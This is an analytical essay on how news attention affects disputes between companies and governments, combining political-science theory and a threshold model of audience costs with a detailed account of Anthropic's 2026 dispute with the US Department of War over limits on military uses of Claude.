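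Low attention also had no effect where officials had nothing to gain from it. Money from groups that agreed with constituents made no more difference after a shock than before, and presidents did not try to hide routine orders. Distraction seems to matter for officials who are under pressure to do something unpopular.

When news coverage falls, a defence ministry that has publicly sworn off a vendor might go back to it, but only if somebody inside the ministry wants the vendor back. If its analysts are content with the replacement, we should expect the fall in coverage to change nothing. If they complain every week that the replacement is worse, the ministry has a reason to relent, and the fall in coverage makes that easier.

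### Applying the findings to company disputes

None of the four studies is about companies. Some of the work they cite is, but it doesn't examine whether a company is more likely to abandon a public position on a busy news day. Djourelova and Durante mention research by DellaVigna and Pollet on companies that announce their earnings on Fridays, and Eisensee and Strömberg mention a 1990 study of media pressure and petrol pricing.

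Companies can choose when to publish at least as freely as presidents can, so it would not be surprising if they announced awkward policy changes on busy news days. It is less clear that distraction would change what they decide. Representatives can get away with more after a shock because constituents rely on the news to learn how they voted. An AI company's engineers and largest customers may hear about a new contract from colleagues, and they can resign or cancel even if the news doesn't cover it.

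The studies also cover much shorter periods than a dispute does. Presidents respond to the next day's news, and the effect on House votes was confined to a day or two around each shock. The disaster study covers the longest period, 40 days, but coverage of a standoff can stay low for many months. By then, coverage is usually low because editors have lost interest, and an official who wants to retreat no longer needs a competing event such as the Olympics to draw attention away.

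A retreat could still renew coverage of the dispute, which gives the official some reason to announce it on a busy news day. The studies are therefore more useful for predicting when a retreat will become public than whether months of low coverage will cause one. They also concern acts that outsiders can see and date, whereas a ministry signing a classified contract has little need to time it around other news.

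Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2024, so the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon took place under unified government. Presidents have shown no sign of timing their executive orders around other news in such periods, and Djourelova and Durante offer a plausible reason. News coverage of executive orders was associated with a rise of about 0.7 points in disapproval of the president under divided government but not under unified government, so presidents had little to gain from hiding orders then.

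On this evidence, we should not expect the Trump administration to have timed its moves against Anthropic to avoid the news, and it may even have wanted the publicity. But criticism can also come from outside Congress. In August 2017, as Hurricane Harvey approached Texas, President Trump pardoned the former sheriff Joe Arpaio and issued a ban on transgender soldiers. The researchers cite this as an example of suspicious timing, although Republicans then controlled both chambers of Congress and the year falls outside their data. This is only one anecdote, but it is a reason not to assume that unified government rules out strategic timing.

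No single dispute could settle whether officials time their actions around other news. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 12.3% at the usual 5% significance threshold would require comparing about 2,900 busy days with 2,900 ordinary ones, or nearly sixteen years in all. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had lasted less than a year by December 2026 and had produced only a handful of major decisions. If either side released an awkward document on the eve of an election, the date alone would be weak evidence that it meant to bury the news, and a leaked memo like Moore's would be far stronger evidence.

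## How publicity changes the bargaining between a company and a state

Companies usually get more of what they want from governments when few people are paying attention. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls this quiet politics, in which officials and organised interests settle policy mostly among themselves because voters aren't interested. In noisy politics, voters follow an issue and parties compete over it. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the closing chapter of his book on the subject, Culpepper (2010) summarises his main finding: "business power goes down as political salience goes up". If this held for every dispute, a company that publicly refused a government demand would weaken its own bargaining position.

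### Takeover law and quiet politics

Culpepper's evidence comes from the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company over its managers' objections. He compared France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In all four, the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred, often despite substantial political opposition.

Politicians' speeches were a poor guide to whether their countries would open up to hostile takeovers. French leaders called for "economic patriotism", while in 1999 the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, declared himself open to hostile takeovers. Yet France dismantled its barriers to takeovers and Germany kept its own. Culpepper (2012), in *The Managerial Origins of Institutional Divergence in France and Germany*, attributes this difference to managers. Many French firms had begun to grow by buying other companies, so their managers gave up the friendly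 shareholdings that had protected them. Because these arrangements were informal, the managers could end them without parliament's help.

The Dutch Liberal Party, which was in government from 1994 to 2006, and large investors wanted to make takeovers easier, but the managers' lobby repeatedly defeated them, according to *The Netherlands and the Myth of the Corporatist Coalition* (Culpepper, 2010). In 1997 a committee led by a former chief executive, with no union members, made forty recommendations on how companies should govern themselves, which Dutch companies essentially ignored. Finance scholars treat the committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, reports Culpepper's reply that the managers got what they most wanted, because their defences against takeovers survived.

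Politicians defer to managers partly because managers know more about the subject. A party could acquire its own expertise and challenge them, but Culpepper (2012) argued in *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay* that doing so makes no sense if voters won't reward it.

Executive pay is his main contrast, because voters do get angry about it. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) describes how the Swiss public learned, after the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, how well managers were paid even when they failed. Campaigners launched an initiative against "fat-cat" salaries, and 67.9% of voters approved it in 2013 despite opposition from business.

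The takeover cases show that managers win when public attention is low. Because attention stayed low throughout, the cases can't show that managers would have lost had it been high. The comparison with executive pay helps, but far more people can form an opinion about a salary than about takeover defences.

*Who Cares about Financialization?* (Callaghan 2013) also disputes the idea that takeovers are too complicated to interest the public. The British public was once very interested in them. General news coverage of takeover bids in The Times peaked in 1959, and even the later takeover booms did not match it. Callaghan argues that coverage declined mainly because takeovers became routine: the first bids caused scandals, regulators learned to handle them, and later bids were less newsworthy. The same could happen to refusals by AI companies. The first company to defy a defence ministry might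 get weeks of coverage and the fifth only a paragraph, in which case publicity would mostly help whoever uses it early.

### Why the weaker side wants an audience

The managers Culpepper studied wanted favourable rules, and in private they were in the stronger bargaining position. A company resisting a military customer may be in the weaker one. It knows its product better than the military does, but the military can cancel the contract, and other parts of the same government can investigate the company or bar it from further work. The company's expertise also gives it little leverage if a rival will accept the military's terms.

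The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider explained why the weaker side in such a contest would want more people involved. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (Schattschneider, 1957), he observed that when a third person joins a fight between two others, the fight changes no matter what the newcomer does. The side that expects to win therefore has reason to keep others out, while the side that expects to lose has reason to let them in, since the result can hardly get worse. Schattschneider called these efforts the privatisation and the socialisation of conflict.

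Going public could bring a company several kinds of allies. Its own engineers might threaten to resign if it gives in, which would make its refusal more believable. Engineers at rival firms might object to taking over the work. Legislators might call hearings, and customers who dislike the government might buy more. None of them would have had a reason to act while the dispute was only over a draft contract.

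Schattschneider was mostly thinking of private quarrels, in which the loser appeals to the government for relief. In these disputes the government is the opponent, so the company has to appeal from one part of it to another, usually from a ministry to the courts or the legislature. This is easier when the government's powers are divided. He also noted that procedures that delay decisions give people more chances to agitate, so a slow appeal can help the company even if it eventually loses.

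The public may also side with the government. Schattschneider's 1960 book *The Semisovereign People*, quoted in Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, adds that a growing conflict is very unlikely to strengthen both sides equally. A government can describe the company as an unelected business trying to overrule the armed forces, and many people will agree. Rival vendors who want the contract may quietly agree too. Going public may still be worthwhile for a company that expects to lose in private, but it is a much larger risk for one that could have got tolerable terms that way.

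### Creating and directing public interest

Morgan and Ibsen amend Culpepper's theory by treating salience as something that people create. Technical issues are less likely to attract public attention, but people can draw attention to them. Morgan and Ibsen cite research by Eileen Keller on German banks, which wanted looser European rules on how much capital they must hold. The banks persuaded other businesses and trade unions that strict rules would reduce lending to small firms, and the public campaign that followed got the rules loosened. So business can win in public if it convinces enough other people that they have something at stake.

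Public warnings from companies can also fail badly. In March 2014 only 13% of British adults named Europe among their top three concerns for the next election. Two years later Britain held a referendum on leaving the European Union, and large companies warned that leaving would damage the economy. Supporters of leaving dismissed the warnings as "Project Fear" and won the vote. Swiss companies had used similar warnings to defeat a proposed inheritance tax. Morgan and Ibsen think the outcomes differed because Swiss businesses were united, whereas some British firms favoured leaving and others kept silent for fear of offending customers or politicians.

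AI companies compete for the same government contracts, which makes it hard for them to stay united. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) warns that governments can play firms off against each other. When a British government made clear after the financial crisis that it would restructure large banks, each bank stopped defending their common interests and worried about its own. A defence ministry with three possible AI suppliers can do the same by offering the contract to whichever drops its limits first.

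Culpepper argued that populist politics turns two traditional strengths of business, expertise and elite status, into weaknesses. An AI company that says its models are too unreliable for a weapon is asking the public to trust its experts over the government's. The company may well be right, but a politician can answer that the armed forces should decide what is reliable.

A government can also be loud in public about one subject while it handles another quietly. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government ran a loud nationalist campaign about culture and immigration while its dealings with foreign manufacturers stayed quiet and friendly. A government could similarly denounce an AI company on television while its officials quietly negotiated with the company about something else.

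Culpepper and Taeku Lee have since surveyed nearly 70,000 people over almost a decade to study what happens when a scandal draws attention to a company. In experiments, they gave some of these people real news stories about corporate scandals, and those who read them generally became more supportive of regulating companies. Stories that focused on victims had about the same effect as stories that simply reported what the company had done. Culpepper and Lee published the results in their book *Billionaire Backlash* and discussed them with Grossmann (2026) in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*

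They argue that scandals activate latent opinion, meaning views that people already hold but have had no occasion to express. In 2010 a US Senate committee released emails in which Goldman Sachs employees disparaged an investment the bank was selling to its clients. Republican senators had been blocking a financial reform bill, and within days they stopped. Culpepper says the senators still opposed the bill but did not want to defend Goldman Sachs on television. Because their views had not changed, one would expect them to resist reform again once the public anger passed. In 2018, Congress exempted more banks from some of the law's requirements.

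California's privacy rules lasted better because their author limited how legislators could change them. After the legislature passed a privacy law in 2018, technology companies began to weaken it through amendments. In 2020 Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer behind the original proposal, put a stricter version to a public vote, with a clause that let legislators strengthen it but not weaken it. It passed with about 56% of the vote.

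These cases are mostly about public anger at companies, so they don't fit well with a company that wants the public on its side. Culpepper and Lee also think corporate scandals sway the public because people seldom associate a company with a party. Political scandals have lost much of their force, since each party's supporters now interpret them differently. Some corporate scandals also divided people by party. When Americans read that Exxon's scientists had predicted climate change while the company stressed the uncertainty, Democrats became more supportive of regulation, but Republicans' views did not change.

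A dispute between an AI company and a presidential administration is political from the start. Many Americans may have a latent dislike of mass surveillance, but if the president's supporters hear that the company is attacking the president, publicity will probably activate their party loyalty before that dislike. A company that refuses the administration will probably win strong support from some people and little from the rest. That is enough to help it recruit, but perhaps not enough to change a law.

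### Audience costs

Publicity also changes how much either side loses by retreating. In the study of international crises, the harm a leader suffers for backing down from a public position is called an audience cost, and the idea can also be applied to companies. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. In this model, backing down hurts a leader more the longer the public confrontation lasts, and the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy facing a dictatorship, is always less likely to retreat.

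Audience costs make a threat more credible, because a leader who was bluffing would be less willing to risk public humiliation. They can also lock in a leader who did not care much about the issue at first but would now be humiliated by conceding. If only one side is locked in and the other realises it, the other side gives way. If both are locked in before either realises that the other is, they may fight a war that neither would have chosen at the start.

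The audience cost covers only the additional loss from breaking a public promise, not the loss of the thing in dispute. Suppose a company promises not to let the police use its model for mass surveillance, then agrees to it. Some engineers would resign over the surveillance even if the chief executive had never promised anything, so only the additional resignations over the broken promise count toward the audience cost.

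That additional cost may be small. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They gave four reasons:

1. Leaders avoid threats that commit them unambiguously, because they want to keep their options open.
2. Citizens care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier.
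3. Citizens care about national honour whether or not the leader has made a threat.
4. Authoritarian governments on the receiving end don't understand the threats in the way the theory assumes.

The theory is hard to disprove partly because leaders who expect heavy audience costs will avoid empty threats, so the costs would rarely be visible even if they were large. Snyder and Borghard tried to address this problem by tracing how leaders reasoned during particular crises. This is better than counting outcomes, but it depends on what the historical record preserves.

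The first objection applies less to a company that has published exactly what it will not do. Anthropic's statement in February 2026 named two uses, which is more specific than most threats leaders make in crises. The fourth objection hardly applies when both sides live in the same country and read the same newspapers. The second and third are more serious. If employees and customers mainly care about surveillance itself, they will punish a company for enabling it whether or not it made a promise, so the promise adds little.

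A public promise makes it easier to recognise when a company backs down. Few outsiders would notice a change in a contract if the company had never told them the old terms. Some employees may also have joined because of the promise.

Snyder and Borghard list several ways that leaders have backed out of clear commitments, and most have an obvious equivalent for a company. A company can say that the new use is not the kind it ruled out, for example because a person still formally approves each strike. It can also say that the government's concessions on other points made the limit unnecessary, that it is deferring to a court, or that this one exception sets no precedent. These explanations work better if the government goes along with them.

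In a public dispute, one side often can't let the other claim victory, because its own supporters are watching. For example, a ministry and a company might both be willing to accept a clause allowing surveillance only with a warrant, and in private they might sign it within a week. But once the minister has promised on television to accept no restrictions and the chief executive has promised never to assist with surveillance, each has to present the clause to their own side as a victory, which embarrasses the other. Publicity has then made a good deal harder to reach, though it may also have saved the company from a bad private one.

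### A threshold model

A simple model shows how these pieces fit together. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. A side holds its position for as long as

V + K × A(t) > C

- V is what the position is worth to that side even if nobody else ever learned that it had given in.
- K is its audience cost for backing down at the peak of attention.
- A(t) is attention t weeks after the peak, as a fraction of the peak.
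- C is the cost of continuing to hold.

Suppose a company expects its refusal to cost $100 million in lost government work over the coming year (C = 100). Backing down when public attention is at its peak would cost it $200 million in customers and staff who feel deceived (K = 200). If nobody were watching, the company would still value its position at $70 million, mainly because it believes in the position and some of its engineers would leave over the work itself (V = 70). Suppose also that attention follows the same pattern as in the invented dispute described earlier, where coverage falls steeply and then levels off.

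| Weeks after the peak | Attention, A(t) | V + K × A(t) if V = 70 | V + K × A(t) if V = 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 270 | 310 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 182 | 222 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 135 | 175 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 110 | 150 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 97 | 137 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 79 | 119 |

With V = 70, the company holds through week three and yields in week four, when the total falls below 100. With V = 110, it never yields, because the position is worth more to it than the cost of holding, even with no public attention. At the peak of attention, the two versions of the company look the same from outside because both refuse firmly and sincerely.

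Near the threshold, small amounts of attention matter a great deal. If V = 95, the company keeps refusing as long as attention stays above 2.5% of its peak. In this example, court filings and other records keep coverage above that level through week 24, so the company yields in week 25. Without them, it would yield in week 7. A lawsuit can therefore prolong a refusal even if the judge never rules.

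Audience costs in this model fall once people stop watching, whereas in Fearon's they rise for as long as the confrontation continues. Fearon's assumption suits a crisis that lasts days or weeks and stays on the front page. Over many months, it seems more likely that people forget. But a public retreat can renew coverage, and A(t) should then be the attention the retreat itself attracts, which may be far more than the dispute was getting that week. The model therefore fits a retreat that outsiders are unlikely to discover, such as a change in a classified contract, better than one the company has to announce.

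V and C also change during a real dispute. Engineers who join a company because of its refusal will be angry if it later gives in, so a few weeks of publicity can raise V for years. C may rise as the company loses more contracts, or fall as new customers replace the lost business. Any lasting effect of attention probably comes from changes like these.

The same inequality applies to the government. Its C includes the cost of doing without the product, and its K includes the embarrassment of backing down to a supplier. If both sides are above their thresholds, they deadlock, but a compromise can become possible as attention falls. Take the company with V = 110, which would never simply give in. Suppose a compromise would leave it $40 million better off than continuing to hold, but its supporters would see the deal as a partial surrender, creating an audience cost of 100 × A(t). The company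 will accept once attention is below 0.40, which happens in week two. Suppose the government would gain $25 million from the compromise and its audience cost would be 150 × A(t). It will accept once attention is below about 0.17, in week four. From then on both sides prefer a deal, even though neither would have signed one when attention was at its peak.

### Three predictions

The model allows three outcomes when coverage fades, depending on the values of V, K and C.

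1. Collapse: audience costs were keeping a side in place, so its position gives way as attention falls. The retreat should come in a lull and show up in supply first.
2. Persistence: the position survives because of something other than attention, such as conviction, the threat of resignations, a court order or a low cost of holding. Changes in coverage should make little difference to either side's conduct.
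3. Compromise: publicity was preventing an agreement that both sides wanted. Once it fades, both should move, probably with wording that lets each of them claim to have conceded nothing.

Culpepper's theory also predicts that organised interests gain influence as the public loses interest, but it doesn't predict the outcome of a dispute. In a procurement dispute, those interests include rival suppliers, who want the company kept out, and perhaps military users who want its product back. The company may also lobby more effectively in private once the government no longer needs to win in public.

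A company that retreats during a lull in coverage may be reacting to the loss of attention or to something else, such as a shortage of money. A second surge of coverage helps to show which. If a hearing or a ruling brings the dispute back into the news and a side that had begun to compromise returns to its earlier position, attention was probably what had kept it from compromising before. If it keeps making concessions despite the coverage, its costs or its convictions have changed.

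Persistence is the hardest of the three to confirm, because a company that has held its position for ten months may not yet have reached the threshold at which it would give in. The evidence is better if the dispute has had very little coverage for some time, holding out still does the company serious harm, and the company has turned down a chance to give in that few people would have noticed. Outsiders seldom learn about such offers unless somebody leaks them or a court makes the documents public.

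## Anthropic and the Pentagon at the height of coverage, January to March 2026

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War began as a private negotiation, and Anthropic had made large concessions before the public heard about it. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and it made similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the national security versions of Claude refuse fewer requests than the commercial ones. By January 2026 the terms for military use also allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

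Those terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the department's GenAI.mil platform, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but not those two. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as undisputed, and most of the chronology below comes from the same list.

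Anthropic therefore made its known concessions in private. In any negotiation, a company would first give up the restrictions it cared about least, so the timing of these concessions does not show that publicity later made Anthropic less willing to compromise.

### From a memo to an ultimatum

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). In it he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. The order covered all vendors and did not mention Anthropic. It came before the publicity, so publicity did not create the demand.

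Between early December and early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The emails were polite, but the two sides were already arguing in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for a hard line against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Hegseth said the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and unnamed people described the talks to reporters. Amodei and Michael complained to each other about the "noise".

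Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that a senior official said in mid-February that the Pentagon might cut Anthropic off. The official said an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, a defence software company, whether the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and had seemed to disapprove. Anthropic denied this. The official also admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival models were "just behind" in specialised government work.

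Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the all-lawful-uses term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

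Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Toropin and O'Brien (2026), in *Anthropic 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands, CEO says*, reported that the company had just received new contract language and thought it made "virtually no progress" on either limit.

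### What each side argued

The Pentagon mainly argued that Congress should make the law and elected leaders should command the armed forces within it, without a supplier's terms of service adding rules that nobody voted for. Michael called Anthropic's limits "not democratic".

The department also had a practical argument, which is harder to dismiss. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as "mass surveillance" or an "autonomous" weapon. The official who spoke to Axios said the military could not negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking a task. Michael later told the court that in a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

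Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, concluded that Anthropic already had the protections it claimed to be fighting for.

Amodei answered that much surveillance is legal. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would not rule that out. On weapons, he argued that current models are too unreliable, and Parnell's assurance described only what the department wanted in February 2026, which could change.

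Anthropic also denied that it was asking for a veto. Its limits existed only in the contract. It could not see how the military used Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it. Amodei had also told the department that he did not object to the use of Claude in the operation that Anthropic's executive had supposedly questioned.

Anthropic had the better argument on surveillance, because the Pentagon's reply covered only surveillance that is already illegal. The Pentagon was reasonable to worry about vague limits, but it could have solved that problem by buying from another company, which Anthropic accepted it was free to do.

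Some people who agreed with Anthropic about weapons still blamed the company. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, thinks chatbots make too many mistakes to control weapons. But she said Anthropic had done more than any other company to exaggerate what chatbots could do, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*.

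### The orders, the designation and the lawsuits

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department of War and others up to six months to phase it out. At 5:14 p.m. Hegseth posted that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company, a decision he called "final".

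Hegseth's post went far beyond what the law he was using allows. That law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them, but only after he has considered less intrusive measures. It does not let him stop a contractor from using Claude for unrelated work. Other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, still began to drop Claude within days. Meanwhile, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

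On 2 March, after the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page memo on the risk, and Hegseth formally made the designation the next day. Yet on the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter at 8:48 that evening.

The same day, a news site published a note Amodei had written to his staff on 27 February, in which he called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the note's tone, offered to supply Claude at a nominal price during the transition, and said Anthropic had much more in common with the department than it had differences.

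Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) mocked how quickly the company had gone from defiance to flattery. Anthropic's tone had changed, but Amodei repeated both limits in the same statement, so the company had not given up its public position.

On 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits, because Hegseth had designated it under two laws and it could challenge one of the designations only in the federal appeals court in Washington. Its main case, in San Francisco, also covered the president's order. Michael said that day that the lawsuits would not change the department's decision, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal* (2026).

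### How much attention the dispute got

On 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 US adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that only 12% had heard "a lot" about the dispute, while 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all". Yet 67% thought that technology companies had a duty to restrict how customers use their products, even against the government's wishes.

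The survey probably understates peak awareness, since it came before Amodei's refusal and Trump's order. Even so, a dispute can lead the technology news for weeks without most people following it. The 67% who favoured limits were mostly expressing a general view about companies, and many probably knew little about this one.

Change Research, another polling firm, surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March and named no outside client. It told them that Anthropic's rules limit military uses of its technology "to prevent misuse", and that Hegseth had said AI companies have a duty to support national defence "without conditions". According to *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth, while 21% were unsure.

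That wording probably helped Anthropic. It attributed a good motive to the company and left out the word "lawful", on which the Pentagon's case depended. Respondents told that the military wanted to use Claude only for lawful purposes might have answered differently.

Republicans' answers varied most with the question.

| Question | All respondents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Companies have a responsibility to set limits (ITIF) | 67% | 65% |
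| Companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance, rather than having to give the military full access (ITIF) | 53% | 43% |
| Penalising Anthropic is government overreach, among those aware of the dispute (ITIF) | 50% | 39% |
| Sides with Anthropic rather than Hegseth (Change Research) | 47% | 14% |

Most Republicans supported limits in principle, but few sided with Anthropic against a member of Trump's cabinet. We would expect this if publicity activates party loyalty more than dislike of surveillance. The comparison is rough, because the two pollsters surveyed different groups and Trump attacked Anthropic in the days between the surveys.

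Data for Progress ran a third poll, of 1,251 likely voters, from 6 to 8 March. Demand Progress published the results in *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) as part of a campaign against warrantless surveillance, so the choice of questions deserves some suspicion. 53% of respondents said the government should not be able to force AI companies to give unrestricted access for military operations, and 66%, including 52% of Republicans, said the same about access for analysing Americans' personal data. Anthropic seems to have had more public support on surveillance than on military use in general.

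Unlike polls, app downloads show what some people did. Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States on Saturday 28 February. By Monday it had overtaken ChatGPT in US downloads across all phones for the first time. Sensor Tower (2026), an app research firm, also found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% that Saturday from the day before.

These figures describe a sudden change in downloads over a few days. ChatGPT remained larger, with a user base that Digiday put at around 900 million, while the publication cited an estimate of 10 million daily users for Claude. Downloading a free app also takes little commitment. Still, people were clearly reacting to the dispute, and OpenAI noticed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the rushed announcement of its agreement "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

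### What publicity changed for customers and allies

Publicity attracted consumers to Anthropic, but the government's response worried its business customers, more than a hundred of whom contacted the company about the risks of being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic's finance chief estimated that the designation could reduce 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to several billion dollars. Anthropic produced the estimate for a lawsuit in which large losses helped its case, but even the lower end would exceed the $200 million ceiling of its agreement with the Pentagon.

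Some of this harm came from the government's own publicity. According to S&P Global, Anthropic's lawyer told the court on 24 March that more than 13 million people had read Hegseth's post. The government's lawyer conceded at the same hearing that the post had no legal effect, which a contractor reading it in February could not have known.

Going public also brought Anthropic allies, as Schattschneider would have predicted. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that dozens of researchers from OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a letter to the court supporting Anthropic. Microsoft filed its own brief about the cost to contractors. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who was not seeking reelection, called the Pentagon's handling of the dispute unprofessional, and the Democratic senator Mark Warner accused the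 Pentagon of bullying.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was a more surprising supporter of Anthropic because he had led Project Maven, the military AI project that Google left after its employees protested in 2018. He wrote that he was more sympathetic to Anthropic than he had been to Google, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026).

None of these allies got the Pentagon to accept the two limits, but their briefs helped show in court that the government's actions threatened companies other than Anthropic. Publicity did not unite Anthropic's investors either. Mathews (2026) reported in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* that they held opposing views of the standoff.

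### Whether publicity prevented a settlement

Tillis asked reporters, "Why in the hell are we having this discussion in public?" and advised the Pentagon to work out Anthropic's concerns "behind closed doors".

There is good evidence that publicity made the penalty worse. The department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while the two limits were in force, and nothing in the record mentions a supply-chain risk until after the talks became public. In his memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that the risk had grown from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat. He gave several reasons, including Anthropic's insistence on its terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

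It is less clear that publicity made the department unwilling to settle. Michael was still exchanging contract language with Amodei on 4 March, five days after Hegseth called his decision final and when coverage was near its height. If fear of appearing to back down had ruled out any deal, Michael would have had little reason to keep negotiating. Perhaps the department thought it could punish Anthropic publicly and then quietly sign a contract. Michael may also have used the designation as leverage for better terms.

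The talks broke down within days of that email. By then Anthropic had received the designation letter, Amodei's note about OpenAI had leaked, and the company had sued. Any of these could have ended the talks, and Michael had written on 4 March that he was running out of time. We also don't know how the final draft dealt with the two limits. Amodei said the talks had covered ways to serve the department while respecting both, which is some evidence that Anthropic had not agreed to drop the limits.

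### How publicity became part of the legal case

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from punishing people or companies for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

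The government's lawyers argued that the designation resulted from Anthropic's attempt to restrict the military's use of Claude, not from its open criticism of the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Michael's complaint about the press and Hegseth's description of Anthropic's conduct as "a master class in arrogance" made that argument harder to believe.

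At the hearing on 24 March, Judge Rita Lin asked whether the government was punishing Anthropic for bringing public scrutiny to a contract dispute. The government conceded it had no evidence that Anthropic could update Claude on Pentagon systems without the department's consent. It also conceded that Hegseth's letters to Congress lacked the legally required discussion of less intrusive measures.

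Two days later Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She wrote that the government seemed motivated by "a desire to make an example of Anthropic for its public stance" (quoted in Reason's *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'*, 2026). She also wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

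The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the government from enforcing Trump's directive, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation at issue in San Francisco. Lin delayed the order for a week to let the government appeal. The Pentagon remained free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers, so Anthropic won protection from the wider penalties but did not get the contract terms it wanted.

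Publicity therefore helped provoke the penalties and then helped Anthropic challenge them. If the company had refused in private, the government might never have retaliated. If the government had retaliated anyway, Anthropic would have found it harder to prove why. It would still have had other grounds for a challenge, because Lin also found that the designation probably broke the law on supply-chain risks and was "arbitrary and capricious", and neither finding depended on Anthropic's public statements.

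The injunction could keep protecting Anthropic after the news coverage faded, but it did not cover Hegseth's second designation. AEI explains that this designation was a matter for the appeals court in Washington, which had not yet ruled on it.

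## Anthropic and the Pentagon after the peak, April to December 2026

The polls from February and March cannot show how far attention to the dispute fell afterwards, because the pollsters asked all their questions within three weeks of Hegseth's ultimatum. Repeating ITIF's question later in the year wouldn't have helped much, because somebody who had heard "a lot" by March could truthfully say so again in November without having read anything about the dispute since April. Pollsters could measure later attention better by asking what people had heard in the past month.

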